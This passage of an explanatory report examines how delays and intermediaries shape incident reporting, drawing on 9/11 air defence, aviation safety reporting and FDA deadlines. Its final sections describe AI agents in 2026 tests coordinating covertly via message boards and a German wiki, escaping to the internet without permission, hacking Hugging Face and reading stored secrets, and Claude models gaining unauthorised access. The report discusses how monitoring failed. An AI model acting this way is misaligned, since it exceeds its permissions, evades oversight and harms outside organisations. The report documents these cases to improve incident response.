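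The number of layers may also matter less than who occupies them. In the mathematical model in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), each intermediary knows what superiors want and decides how much to pass on. When the person at the top faces a yes-or-no decision, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches them, regardless of how many others there are. On this view, a company that removed half its tiers would gain little if it kept the executive with the most to lose from a report. Tullock's argument applies better to misunderstandings, because each additional person could introduce one.

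*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) offers a theory of why reluctant intermediaries might be common. Reporting a risk helps the organisation but invites scrutiny of the person who reports it. People who stay quiet are therefore more likely to succeed, and their colleagues copy them.

Downs proposed adding direct channels while keeping the ordinary ones. He argued that senior officials need the direct channels, even though they look wasteful, to find out how much the ordinary ones distort reports. Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had staff two levels below him send him a page of notes every week, which the managers in between could not edit.

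### Two routes to the fighters

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. A fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The 9/11 Commission used tapes and logs to reconstruct how news of each hijacking travelled from air traffic controllers to the military.

Under the prescribed procedure, a controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up through managers to the Washington headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. The FAA's hijack coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters to follow five miles behind the hijacked plane, and the centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense. Orders would then go down through NORAD to its regional air defence sectors. The procedure assumed that the plane would be easy to identify and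 that there would be time to complete these steps.

The sector responsible for all four flights was the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), in New York State.

| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | NEADS hears about the flight | Crash | Warning of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 08:25 | 08:38 | 08:46 | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 08:53 | 09:03 | 09:03 | None |
| American 77 | 09:21 | 09:34, as missing | 09:37 | None |
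| United 93 | 09:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The nine minutes of warning came from a direct call by the FAA's Boston Center. Its managers had told their superiors about American 11, as the rules required, and the news reached headquarters by 08:32, but headquarters did not ask the Pentagon for fighters. At 08:34 Boston Center began trying to contact the military directly, including at a former fighter base that no longer kept aircraft on alert. It reached NEADS just before 08:38. The commander there telephoned a general, who recalled telling him to launch the fighters and get authorisation later.

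Even this was too late. The fighters took off at 08:53 from a base 153 miles from New York, and nobody could tell them where to go because the hijackers had turned off the plane's transponder, the device that identifies it to controllers. If Boston had called at 08:25 and the later steps had taken just as long, the fighters would have taken off at about 08:40. At the speed they later flew to Manhattan, they would have arrived at about 08:56, ten minutes after the first crash but seven minutes before the second. They would still have had to find United 175 and get an order from the president or the defense secretary to shoot it down.

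Overloaded intermediaries blocked the report that United 175 had been hijacked. At about 08:55, a manager at New York Center tried to tell regional managers about a second hijacking, but was told that they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and could not be disturbed.

United 93 is the clearest case of warning time lost by deferring to superiors. At about 09:36, staff at Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national Command Center, in Virginia, told them that people well above them had to make that decision and were working on it. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center reminded headquarters that somebody would have to decide, and was told that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters ever made the request. If Cleveland had called NEADS at 09:36, the military would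 have had 27 minutes' warning, three times as much as for American 11, and fighters from Virginia were already in the air. Senior officials at headquarters received frequent updates on the flight throughout this time, but passed none of the information to the military.

The Command Center was a more useful intermediary in other ways. Each regional centre knew only part of what was happening, so the Command Center set up a conference call for Boston to brief New York and Cleveland. The call did not include Indianapolis Center, which was handling American 77. When that plane vanished from radar at 08:56, the controller knew nothing about the other hijackings and assumed it had suffered a serious breakdown and crashed. Indianapolis asked the authorities to look for wreckage while the plane was flying towards Washington. Someone who had connected the disappearance with the other hijackings could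 have started a search for a hijacked plane much sooner.

The Command Center also acted without waiting for approval. At 09:25, it ordered a nationwide stop to take-offs while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. After the Pentagon crash, its operations manager ordered every aircraft to land, and about 4,500 soon did.

### A report of a plane that had already crashed

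At 09:21, Boston Center told NEADS that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The plane had hit the World Trade Center 35 minutes earlier. Boston had received the false report from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission never identified its original source. The direct channel from Boston to NEADS therefore delivered an error that had already passed through the top of the ordinary hierarchy.

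The NEADS technician asked several times whether the report was right, but always asked the same caller. American Airlines' headquarters had known since 09:16 that Flight 11 had hit the tower, so a call to the airline could have settled the question.

The exchange also shows uncertainty absorption. The caller from Boston described the news as the latest report, offered to confirm the aircraft's identity, and said the location was an assumption. Moments later, the mission crew commander told the NEADS battle commander, without any of these caveats, that American 11 was "still airborne" and heading for Washington.

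NEADS launched two fighters from Langley in Virginia in response. It had only four fighters on alert, so it committed half of them to a false report. By luck, this sent fighters towards a city that really was under threat. While asking another FAA centre about American 11, NEADS also learned by chance that American 77 was missing. But the Langley pilots misunderstood their orders and flew out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

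The 9/11 Commission describes four warnings that Boston Center gave NEADS by telephone that morning. The first call about American 11 was right, as was a call at 09:36 about an unidentified aircraft near the White House. The other two were the false report about American 11 and a guess that Delta 1989 might be hijacked, because it was the same type of plane as the first two hijacked flights and had left the same airport. The Delta flight never turned off its transponder, and NEADS soon learned it was safe.

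Getting one in two right is poor for a finished report but quite good for warnings that take a minute to give. FAA headquarters would not necessarily have removed the errors, since it was the source of one of them.

### An intermediary that pilots trust

Aviation also has one of the best-known examples of a useful intermediary. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975, collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. The FAA can punish the people who send these reports, so it handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator.

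NASA's analysts screen incoming reports and can telephone the sender to fill in gaps. They then remove names and other identifying details. If a report suggests a hazard that needs prompt action, the analysts send an alert message to the FAA or another organisation that can address it. With certain exceptions, such as accidents and crimes, the FAA cannot use the reports to take action against the people who sent them. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can also usually avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it from another source.

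By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, the reports included safety information unavailable from any other source. This suggests NASA's role brings in reports that people would not otherwise have made, though it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

NASA's analysts can add to a report because they know who sent it and can call that person with questions before removing the name. They couldn't do this if reports were anonymous from the start. Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make follow-up difficult or impossible, and that many people fear exposure even when a system promises them anonymity.

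The ASRS would be a poor way to report an attack in progress. NASA removes identifying details to protect the sender, but this also removes information that a rescuer or investigator might need. The success of the ASRS supports putting a neutral organisation between workers and their regulator, but not adding an intermediary to an emergency call.

The same design has also failed on American railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar NASA programme and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener. These companies compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and harms from general-purpose AI occur in many industries at once. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

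### What makes a tier worth its delay

Useful tiers usually have evidence that earlier tiers lacked. American Airlines could have told NEADS what had happened to its plane, and NASA's analysts can ask a pilot for a missing detail. The senior officials at FAA headquarters received updates on United 93 from the people already tracking it, so their review couldn't make the report more reliable. Their approval would have been useful only if they had given it quickly.

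It also helps if the people in a tier have nothing to gain or lose from the report. A neutral intermediary may be more trustworthy than the government agency because, as Wei and Heim point out, regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that might reflect badly on them. Neutral people can still make mistakes, as when the FAA reported that American 11 was still flying after it had crashed, though nobody there had any obvious reason to want that to be true.

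A time limit prevents a tier from blocking a report by doing nothing. If Cleveland Center had been free to call the military after ten minutes without a decision, NEADS would have heard about United 93 at about 09:46, 17 minutes before it crashed. But some false reports would get through unexamined, so the limit should be shortest where a false alarm does little harm.

Tiers should also forward the original report with any summary. If NEADS staff had played the battle commander a recording of Boston's call, he would have heard the caller's doubts. Originals also help correct later accounts. In 2003, NORAD officials testified that a warning at 09:24 had concerned American 77. The tapes showed that the warning was the false report about American 11, and that the military had received much less useful warning than officials had claimed.

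A recipient who gets the original report may still not understand it. Experts use jargon because it is precise, as Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* points out, but outsiders can misread it. Many officials also start with mistaken beliefs. Rogger and Somani, in *Hierarchy and Information*, compared public officials' beliefs with objective data and found that 49% made errors of at least half the true value. Briefing officials reduced their errors by only a quarter of a standard deviation. A decision-maker will often need a short explanation as well as the original.

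A duty to forward original reports can also conflict with protecting the reporter. The ASRS resolves this by keeping the report's substance and removing the reporter's identity. This works less well in a small AI team, where the technical details alone may reveal who wrote the report.

### Lawyers, evaluators and whistleblower lines

A company's lawyers rarely have independent evidence about an incident, and their client has a large stake in how the report describes it. But they know whether the law requires a report, which an engineer may not. The company could therefore let them advise on a notice and add a separate comment, but not rewrite the notice or hold it indefinitely. The agency would then receive the security team's own words along with any comment from the lawyers. In the invented case, lawyers and executives received the security team's findings at 19:10 on Saturday and took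 19 hours to approve a report. With a four-hour limit on their review, the notice would have gone out at 23:10, 15 hours sooner.

This arrangement could backfire if engineers started writing with a hostile reader in mind. They might leave out their suspicions or discuss them only by telephone, so those suspicions would be missing from the text before the lawyers saw it. Legally protecting the contents of a notice, as EU law does for aviation reports, would reduce this risk.

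Outside evaluators, who test developers' models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, are better placed to add evidence. After an incident, an evaluator could try to reproduce the failure and check whether the developer's fix works. But this work can take days, and an evaluator usually can't see a customer's conversations unless the developer shares them. Evaluators would therefore contribute more to a follow-up report than to a first notice.

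Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest if they depend on the developer for access or income. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "safe harbors", or legal protections, for these evaluators, and argues that these could bring out information that developers do not disclose. Such protections would address the fear of a lawsuit but not the fear of losing the next contract. Requiring evaluators to send serious findings to the developer and the agency at the same time would help, because the developer could no longer persuade them to keep quiet.

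Bommasani and colleagues also recommend clear protections for whistleblowers. A whistleblower line lets employees report directly when their company is unwilling to, and it can serve the purpose Downs had in mind. If employees described ten serious incidents in a year and the company had reported only two of them, the agency would have good reason to ask about the other eight.

However, an employee may see only part of an incident and make a plausible but mistaken guess, as Boston Center did about Delta 1989. The people who answer the line should therefore be able to call the employee back and contact the possible victim. This is a reason to keep callers' names confidential rather than make every call anonymous.

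It is less clear who should run such a line. A company's own legal department has too large a stake. A regulator can act on a call immediately, but employees may fear that it will reveal their identity during an enforcement case. A body without enforcement powers, like NASA in aviation, might win more trust, but it would have to pass urgent calls to someone else, which would add another tier to the chain. One solution would be to have that body run the line but require it to connect any caller who describes harm in progress to the regulator's duty officer.

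The line would also need enough staff. Downs argued that demand for a free service always rises until it exhausts the agency's capacity, and that the agency then uses long delays and lengthy forms to discourage people.

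## Do short deadlines produce useful reports?

A legal deadline limits how long a company's engineers, lawyers and executives can hold a report. Supporters expect short deadlines to bring out information that companies would otherwise hold back. Sceptics expect companies to miss the deadlines, send reports with little information, or report everything so that nobody can accuse them of leaving something out. Much of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sets deadlines for safety reports on drugs and medical devices.

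### Too many reports from cancer trials

A company testing a new drug must send the FDA an expedited report when a patient has a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The company has 15 days to report, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year, or about 70 every working day.

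Jarow, Khozin and colleagues audited a random sample of 160 reports that the office received in 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). Given the sample size, the true share was probably between 9% and 20%.

According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), more than half of the 160 reports described reactions that the company had already listed in its brochure for the trial's doctors. Only 38 described a reaction that was serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, and 16 of those concerned events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway.

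Looking up a reaction in a brochure takes minutes, so a longer deadline would probably not have prevented most of these reports. The auditors blamed fear of liability, unclear thresholds and differences between countries' rules. The FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) describes one such difference. Under an international guideline, a company should report if either it or the trial doctor suspects the drug caused the reaction, but the US rule leaves that judgement to the company. A company running trials in several countries may find it simplest to follow the broader rule everywhere. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow argued that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

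One informative report in seven may be an acceptable rate if finding it justifies the effort of reading about six useless ones, which is plausible when patients are still taking the drug. But Jarow and colleagues warn that useless reports can also hide real signals, and companies could have removed many of these reports with almost no delay. The audit also doesn't show how many of the 22 informative reports led anyone to change a trial.

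The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of useless reports by tightening its definitions in 2010. For events such as heart attacks in elderly patients, it told companies to check whether the rate was higher among those taking the drug. The number of reports per drug under test still rose slightly after the change.

Companies were later advised to identify in advance the serious events they would expect in their patients. Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports*, drew up such a list for lung cancer. FDA (2025) announced final guidance that makes it easier to compare groups without revealing which patients received the drug. The agency did not say in the announcement whether the share of informative reports has risen since the audit.

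### Late reports about medical devices

The FDA usually learns of medical device injuries from the manufacturer. The deadlines below, from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, all start when the reporter becomes aware of the event.

| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
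| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

A hospital and a manufacturer that each use all the time they are allowed can take about six weeks to tell the FDA about a serious injury without missing a deadline. Hospitals report deaths directly to the FDA as well as through the manufacturer, so a slow manufacturer cannot delay the hospital's report. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions.

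The manufacturer can meet the 30-day deadline before it finishes its investigation. The current rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, lets it file an incomplete report, explain what is missing and send the rest later.

Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a BMJ study in which Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined how well manufacturers meet the deadline. For each of the 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers filed from September 2019 to December 2022, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

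Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a figure of over 1.2 million late reports, but 685,094 of these had unusable dates, so only about 600,000 were demonstrably late. Among reports with usable dates, 84% were on time and 11% took more than six months.

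About 7% of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Manufacturers may therefore prioritize the worst events, although some reports with unusable dates could also have been late. Reports were late more often for high-risk device types (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). This suggests that most manufacturers can meet a 30-day limit, and that the FDA could achieve more by pursuing a few companies than by shortening the deadline for everyone.

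The researchers could not determine why reports were late. They suggest that some manufacturers may have withheld information and others may have needed time to verify it. Verification is a weak explanation for the two-thirds of late reports that took more than six months, because a manufacturer can file before it has finished checking.

A BD spokesperson gave MedTech Dive another explanation, saying the reports came from a review of two million service records dating back to 2018, not from customer complaints. The review was connected with an inspection in March 2020. If so, much of the delay came before anyone recognised that the records described reportable events. As with outbreaks, a shorter notification deadline would not have removed that delay.

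One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its on-time reports arrived steadily, but the late ones all arrived in the month the company recalled the device. The company may have been holding them back, or the recall may have prompted a search of old files. Either way, the FDA received tens of thousands of reports too late to inform the decision to recall.

### Delaying the clock start

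A company can meet a deadline and still report late if it controls when the clock starts. Under the FDA's draft guidance for drug trials, the 15-day clock starts when the company first receives the information if a single case is clearly suspicious, such as a liver injury of a kind that drugs often cause. If the company can judge events only as a group, the clock starts when it determines that they qualify for reporting. OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting* indicates that the final version still counts the 15 days from the company's determination.

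The 15-day clock starts with the decision that events are reportable, because the first heart attack in a trial may not be reportable, and a clock that started then would run out before anyone knew there was something to report. But suppose the first heart attack happens on 1 March and there have been enough by 1 June to suggest a problem. A committee reviews them on 30 June and decides they qualify, and the company reports on 15 July. The report is on time, although it arrives 44 days after the evidence was sufficient. If the committee postpones its meeting until 30 September, the deadline moves to 15 October.

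A company can gain this time without lying, by meeting rarely, requesting another analysis, or waiting for a doctor to complete a form. The FDA tells companies to follow up incomplete cases promptly, but this is harder to enforce than a fixed number of days. A company also gets more time if it first decides that a life-threatening reaction is not reportable and later reverses that decision. It then has 15 days from the reversal, instead of seven from when it first heard of the reaction.

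The device rules leave less room for this with ordinary reports. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the 30-day clock starts when any employee, even a repair technician, has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The five-day clock is easier to delay. Unless the FDA has already asked for five-day reports on that kind of event, the clock starts only when a manager or someone responsible for reporting becomes aware that action is needed to prevent substantial harm, which is a judgement the company can put off.

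Legislators must likewise choose whether the deadline for reporting an AI incident starts running when any employee knows about the incident or when a manager reaches a conclusion about it. If a company needs to consider several events together, a regulator could require it to hold reviews on fixed dates, so that postponing one would itself be a violation.

### Reports that never arrive

Some incidents are never reported, even late. In the inspector general's study described earlier, American hospitals had no record of about half the known cases of harm. According to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. A deadline has no effect on people who don't think they have anything to report. An enforced deadline could have more effect on the ten events that hospitals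 had recorded and were required to report but didn't.

Surveys of health workers also suggest that many problems go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined studies of harm from medical devices and found that about 45% of health workers had come across such harm, but only about 17% had ever reported any. The results varied widely, and the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only approximate. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that a drug reaction may never reach the national system even when a clinician recognises it.

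Legal protection might persuade more people to report, but its record is mixed. It seems to have helped NASA's confidential system for aviation workers, described earlier. A 2005 US law also lets hospitals share information about errors with Patient Safety Organizations, and generally keeps that information out of lawsuits. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had fallen short in promoting learning on a national scale.

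The two schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of immunity. The aviation scheme, for example, grants immunity only for reports made within a time limit. Neither immunity nor anonymity would help much with the 46% of missed cases, because those staff were not hiding harm they had recognised. A list of specific events that staff must always record would probably help more.

### The wait after a report arrives

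A company meets its deadline when its report arrives, even if nobody reads it for months. Everhart and colleagues also measured delays only up to the day the FDA received each report, so their figures exclude any time the reports spent waiting to be read.

That wait could be long. Manufacturers sent the FDA more than 3,600 initial device reports a day during the study. In 2023 and 2024, the FDA issued 51 safety communications about devices, about one every two weeks. Thousands of reports may describe the same fault, and manufacturers can recall a device themselves, so these figures don't show that staff ignored the other reports. But GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, found that a staff shortage limits the FDA's oversight of device recalls.

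A shorter deadline can lengthen the total delay if it leads companies to send more reports. Suppose an office receives 60 reports each working day and can read 66. The government cuts the deadline from 15 days to seven, and nervous companies start sending 20% more reports, or 72 a day. After a year of 250 working days, 1,500 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 23 working days, which is more than a month and far longer than the eight days saved by the shorter deadline.

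The FDA has tried to make reports quicker to read. Companies used to submit reports from drug trials as PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Since April 2026, the FDA has required commercial companies to submit them as structured data, which software can sort and count. Since 2018, the agency has also let eligible manufacturers report some device malfunctions in quarterly summaries, accepting a longer delay in exchange for fewer reports. This trade is sensible for faults the agency already understands, but not for an attack in progress.

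### Why the effect of a deadline is hard to isolate

Countries set very different deadlines for reporting the same kind of event. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, China requires manufacturers to report a death linked to a medical device within 24 hours. The deadline is ten days in the European Union and Canada, 15 in Japan and 30 in the United States. These countries also differ in their laws and regulators, so comparing their reports could not easily isolate the effect of the deadline.

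Comparisons within the United States have similar problems. The FDA's device database doesn't record which reports fell under the five-day limit, so researchers can't use it to compare how often manufacturers meet that limit and the 30-day one. The 2010 reform of drug trial reporting changed the definitions and when some of the reporting periods began, but kept the limits at seven and 15 days.

An agency could test deadlines by randomly assigning companies a 7-day or 15-day limit, with the same events triggering a report and starting the clock in both groups. It would need to record when each report arrived, when staff read it, and whether it was informative. It would also need to audit a sample of company records for incidents that were never reported. Otherwise, the 7-day limit might appear to work only because companies had become slower to admit that an incident qualified.

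## How two AI incidents were reported and where the time went

Enough dates are public for two incidents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to show where the time went. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of trouble for weeks without realising how serious they were. In the other incident, staff read a ChatGPT user's violent conversations in June 2025 and considered telling the police. Managers decided against it, and the user carried out a mass shooting eight months later.

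### Eight weeks from the first sign to the announcement

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
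| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue | 32 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident | 8 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 2 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, where they remain active until 13 July | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | 5 |
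| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find the link | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 36 |

OpenAI announced the break-in on 20 July, about nine days after it happened early on 11 July. A little over eight of those days passed before the alert on 19 July. Measured from the first sign, the delay was 56 days, 54 of them before the alert, and almost all of it came from failing to recognise or escalate what staff had already seen. However, there was no break-in of this kind to report in May and June. A response in those months might have prevented the incident, while a faster response after 11 July could only have limited the damage and identified the attacker sooner.

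### Signs that nobody put together

The on-call staff who handled the alert on 27 June correctly worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the message board and moving around the internal network, but they mistakenly judged that the test could continue. More checking of the same kind would not have helped, because they already knew what the agents were doing.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their findings also didn't reach the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July, who didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. One team had noticed the board almost six weeks earlier, and on-call staff had found it again eight days earlier.

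On 5 July, staff discovered that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Staff had treated the event as an ordinary security problem, and they quickly reported the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog, on 6 July. Security teams regularly report flaws to software companies, but they had no comparable routine for agents that were cooperating without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing incident categories.

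It is easy to judge the decision on 27 June too harshly in hindsight, as with the warnings at Pearl Harbor. Outsiders can't tell whether it was careless without knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had rightly dismissed. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

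The longest interval before the announcement followed the late-May observation, and that observation is the least documented of the early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so OpenAI's own account is the only public source for what the team saw, and OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

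Better monitoring could also have shortened the delay. OpenAI has software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot this behaviour after studying the incident.

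### One day to find the link

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, after agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it estimates took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said openly that it did not know which model was behind it.

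The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's models were the attackers.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The link therefore took between 12 and 36 hours to establish, which was quick because each company could compare its evidence with records that the other had collected independently.

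OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary when it announced them on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model involved was never meant for release. The full account took another four weeks. Casar complained that the attack was far larger than the first disclosures had suggested, with about 1,200 agents using the message board and some 700 joining the attack. The criticism is fair if the first notice is judged on how well it conveyed the attack's severity. But if OpenAI had waited until it could count the agents, other companies might have learned five weeks later than they did that models under test could do this.

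### When the authorities heard

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, identifies the agency as the FBI and says Hugging Face contacted it before hearing from OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the outlet's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

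It is not publicly known when OpenAI first told a government agency about the incident. On 23 July, two days after the incident became public, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not say who briefed him or when. For *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs asked the FBI whether OpenAI had contacted it, but the FBI declined to comment. In late August, an OpenAI spokesperson promised to share the technical report with relevant authorities, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). On 2 September, Casar objected that OpenAI's written answers still did not name any agency it had told.

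OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report, since a California official told legislators that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to Mission Local. Even if OpenAI called the FBI as soon as it found the link, law enforcement had already held a report of an attack by an unidentified AI system for at least four days.

### Who can now stop a test

OpenAI has since begun adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. According to OpenAI's technical report, the procedure will rank events by severity and specify which ones staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. All three happened before or during the attack on Hugging Face. The triggers depend on what a model does, so staff would not need to establish harm or a cause before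 escalating.

The procedure will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Previously, a test continued until somebody decided to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is a sensible trade-off between delay and checking, because staff can restart a paused test, so a false alarm wastes only some computing time and researchers' effort. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would probably have come before both.

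The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The activity was real, so responders could not have called the alert false, but they might not have rated it severe enough for the rule to apply. The published changes would get information to the right people inside OpenAI sooner, but they set no deadline for telling a government and would change little else in the reporting chain.

### How quickly Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs

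OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by Friday it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It notified the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

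Anthropic therefore took three days from discovery to notify those affected and six to publish. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and published the next day. But OpenAI's task was easier, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack and announced it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they needed a prompt call more, but Anthropic contacted them only after a weekend. It does not explain the gap. A short call on Friday could have given the two organisations three more days to change stolen passwords.

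Those three days were a small part of the total delay. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, so they went undiscovered for at least 85 days. At OpenAI, too, most of the delay came before anyone recognised there was something to report.

Anthropic's review is also some of the best evidence for announcing an incident before the investigation is over. The review began two days after OpenAI's first notice. If OpenAI had announced nothing until its technical report, and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, the affected organisations would have heard 36 days later than they did.

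Meta disclosed a similar incident days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the attack. Without the date Meta discovered its incident, nobody can calculate how long the company took to report it.

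OpenAI was much slower to disclose another case, in which its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company kept quiet about this for weeks. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents in late August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. OpenAI said it handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developers' intentions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It accepted that its practices for disclosing misalignment "need to expand". How staff labelled an event thus largely determined whether the public heard about it in a day or not at all.

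By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 outside organisations, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The criteria for these notices covered cases where a model had got past an organisation's security or harmed its website, even if no one had classed them as security incidents.

### The account that OpenAI did not report to police

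On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a school and other people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Police alleged the attacker killed eight people and injured about 25 before committing suicide, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

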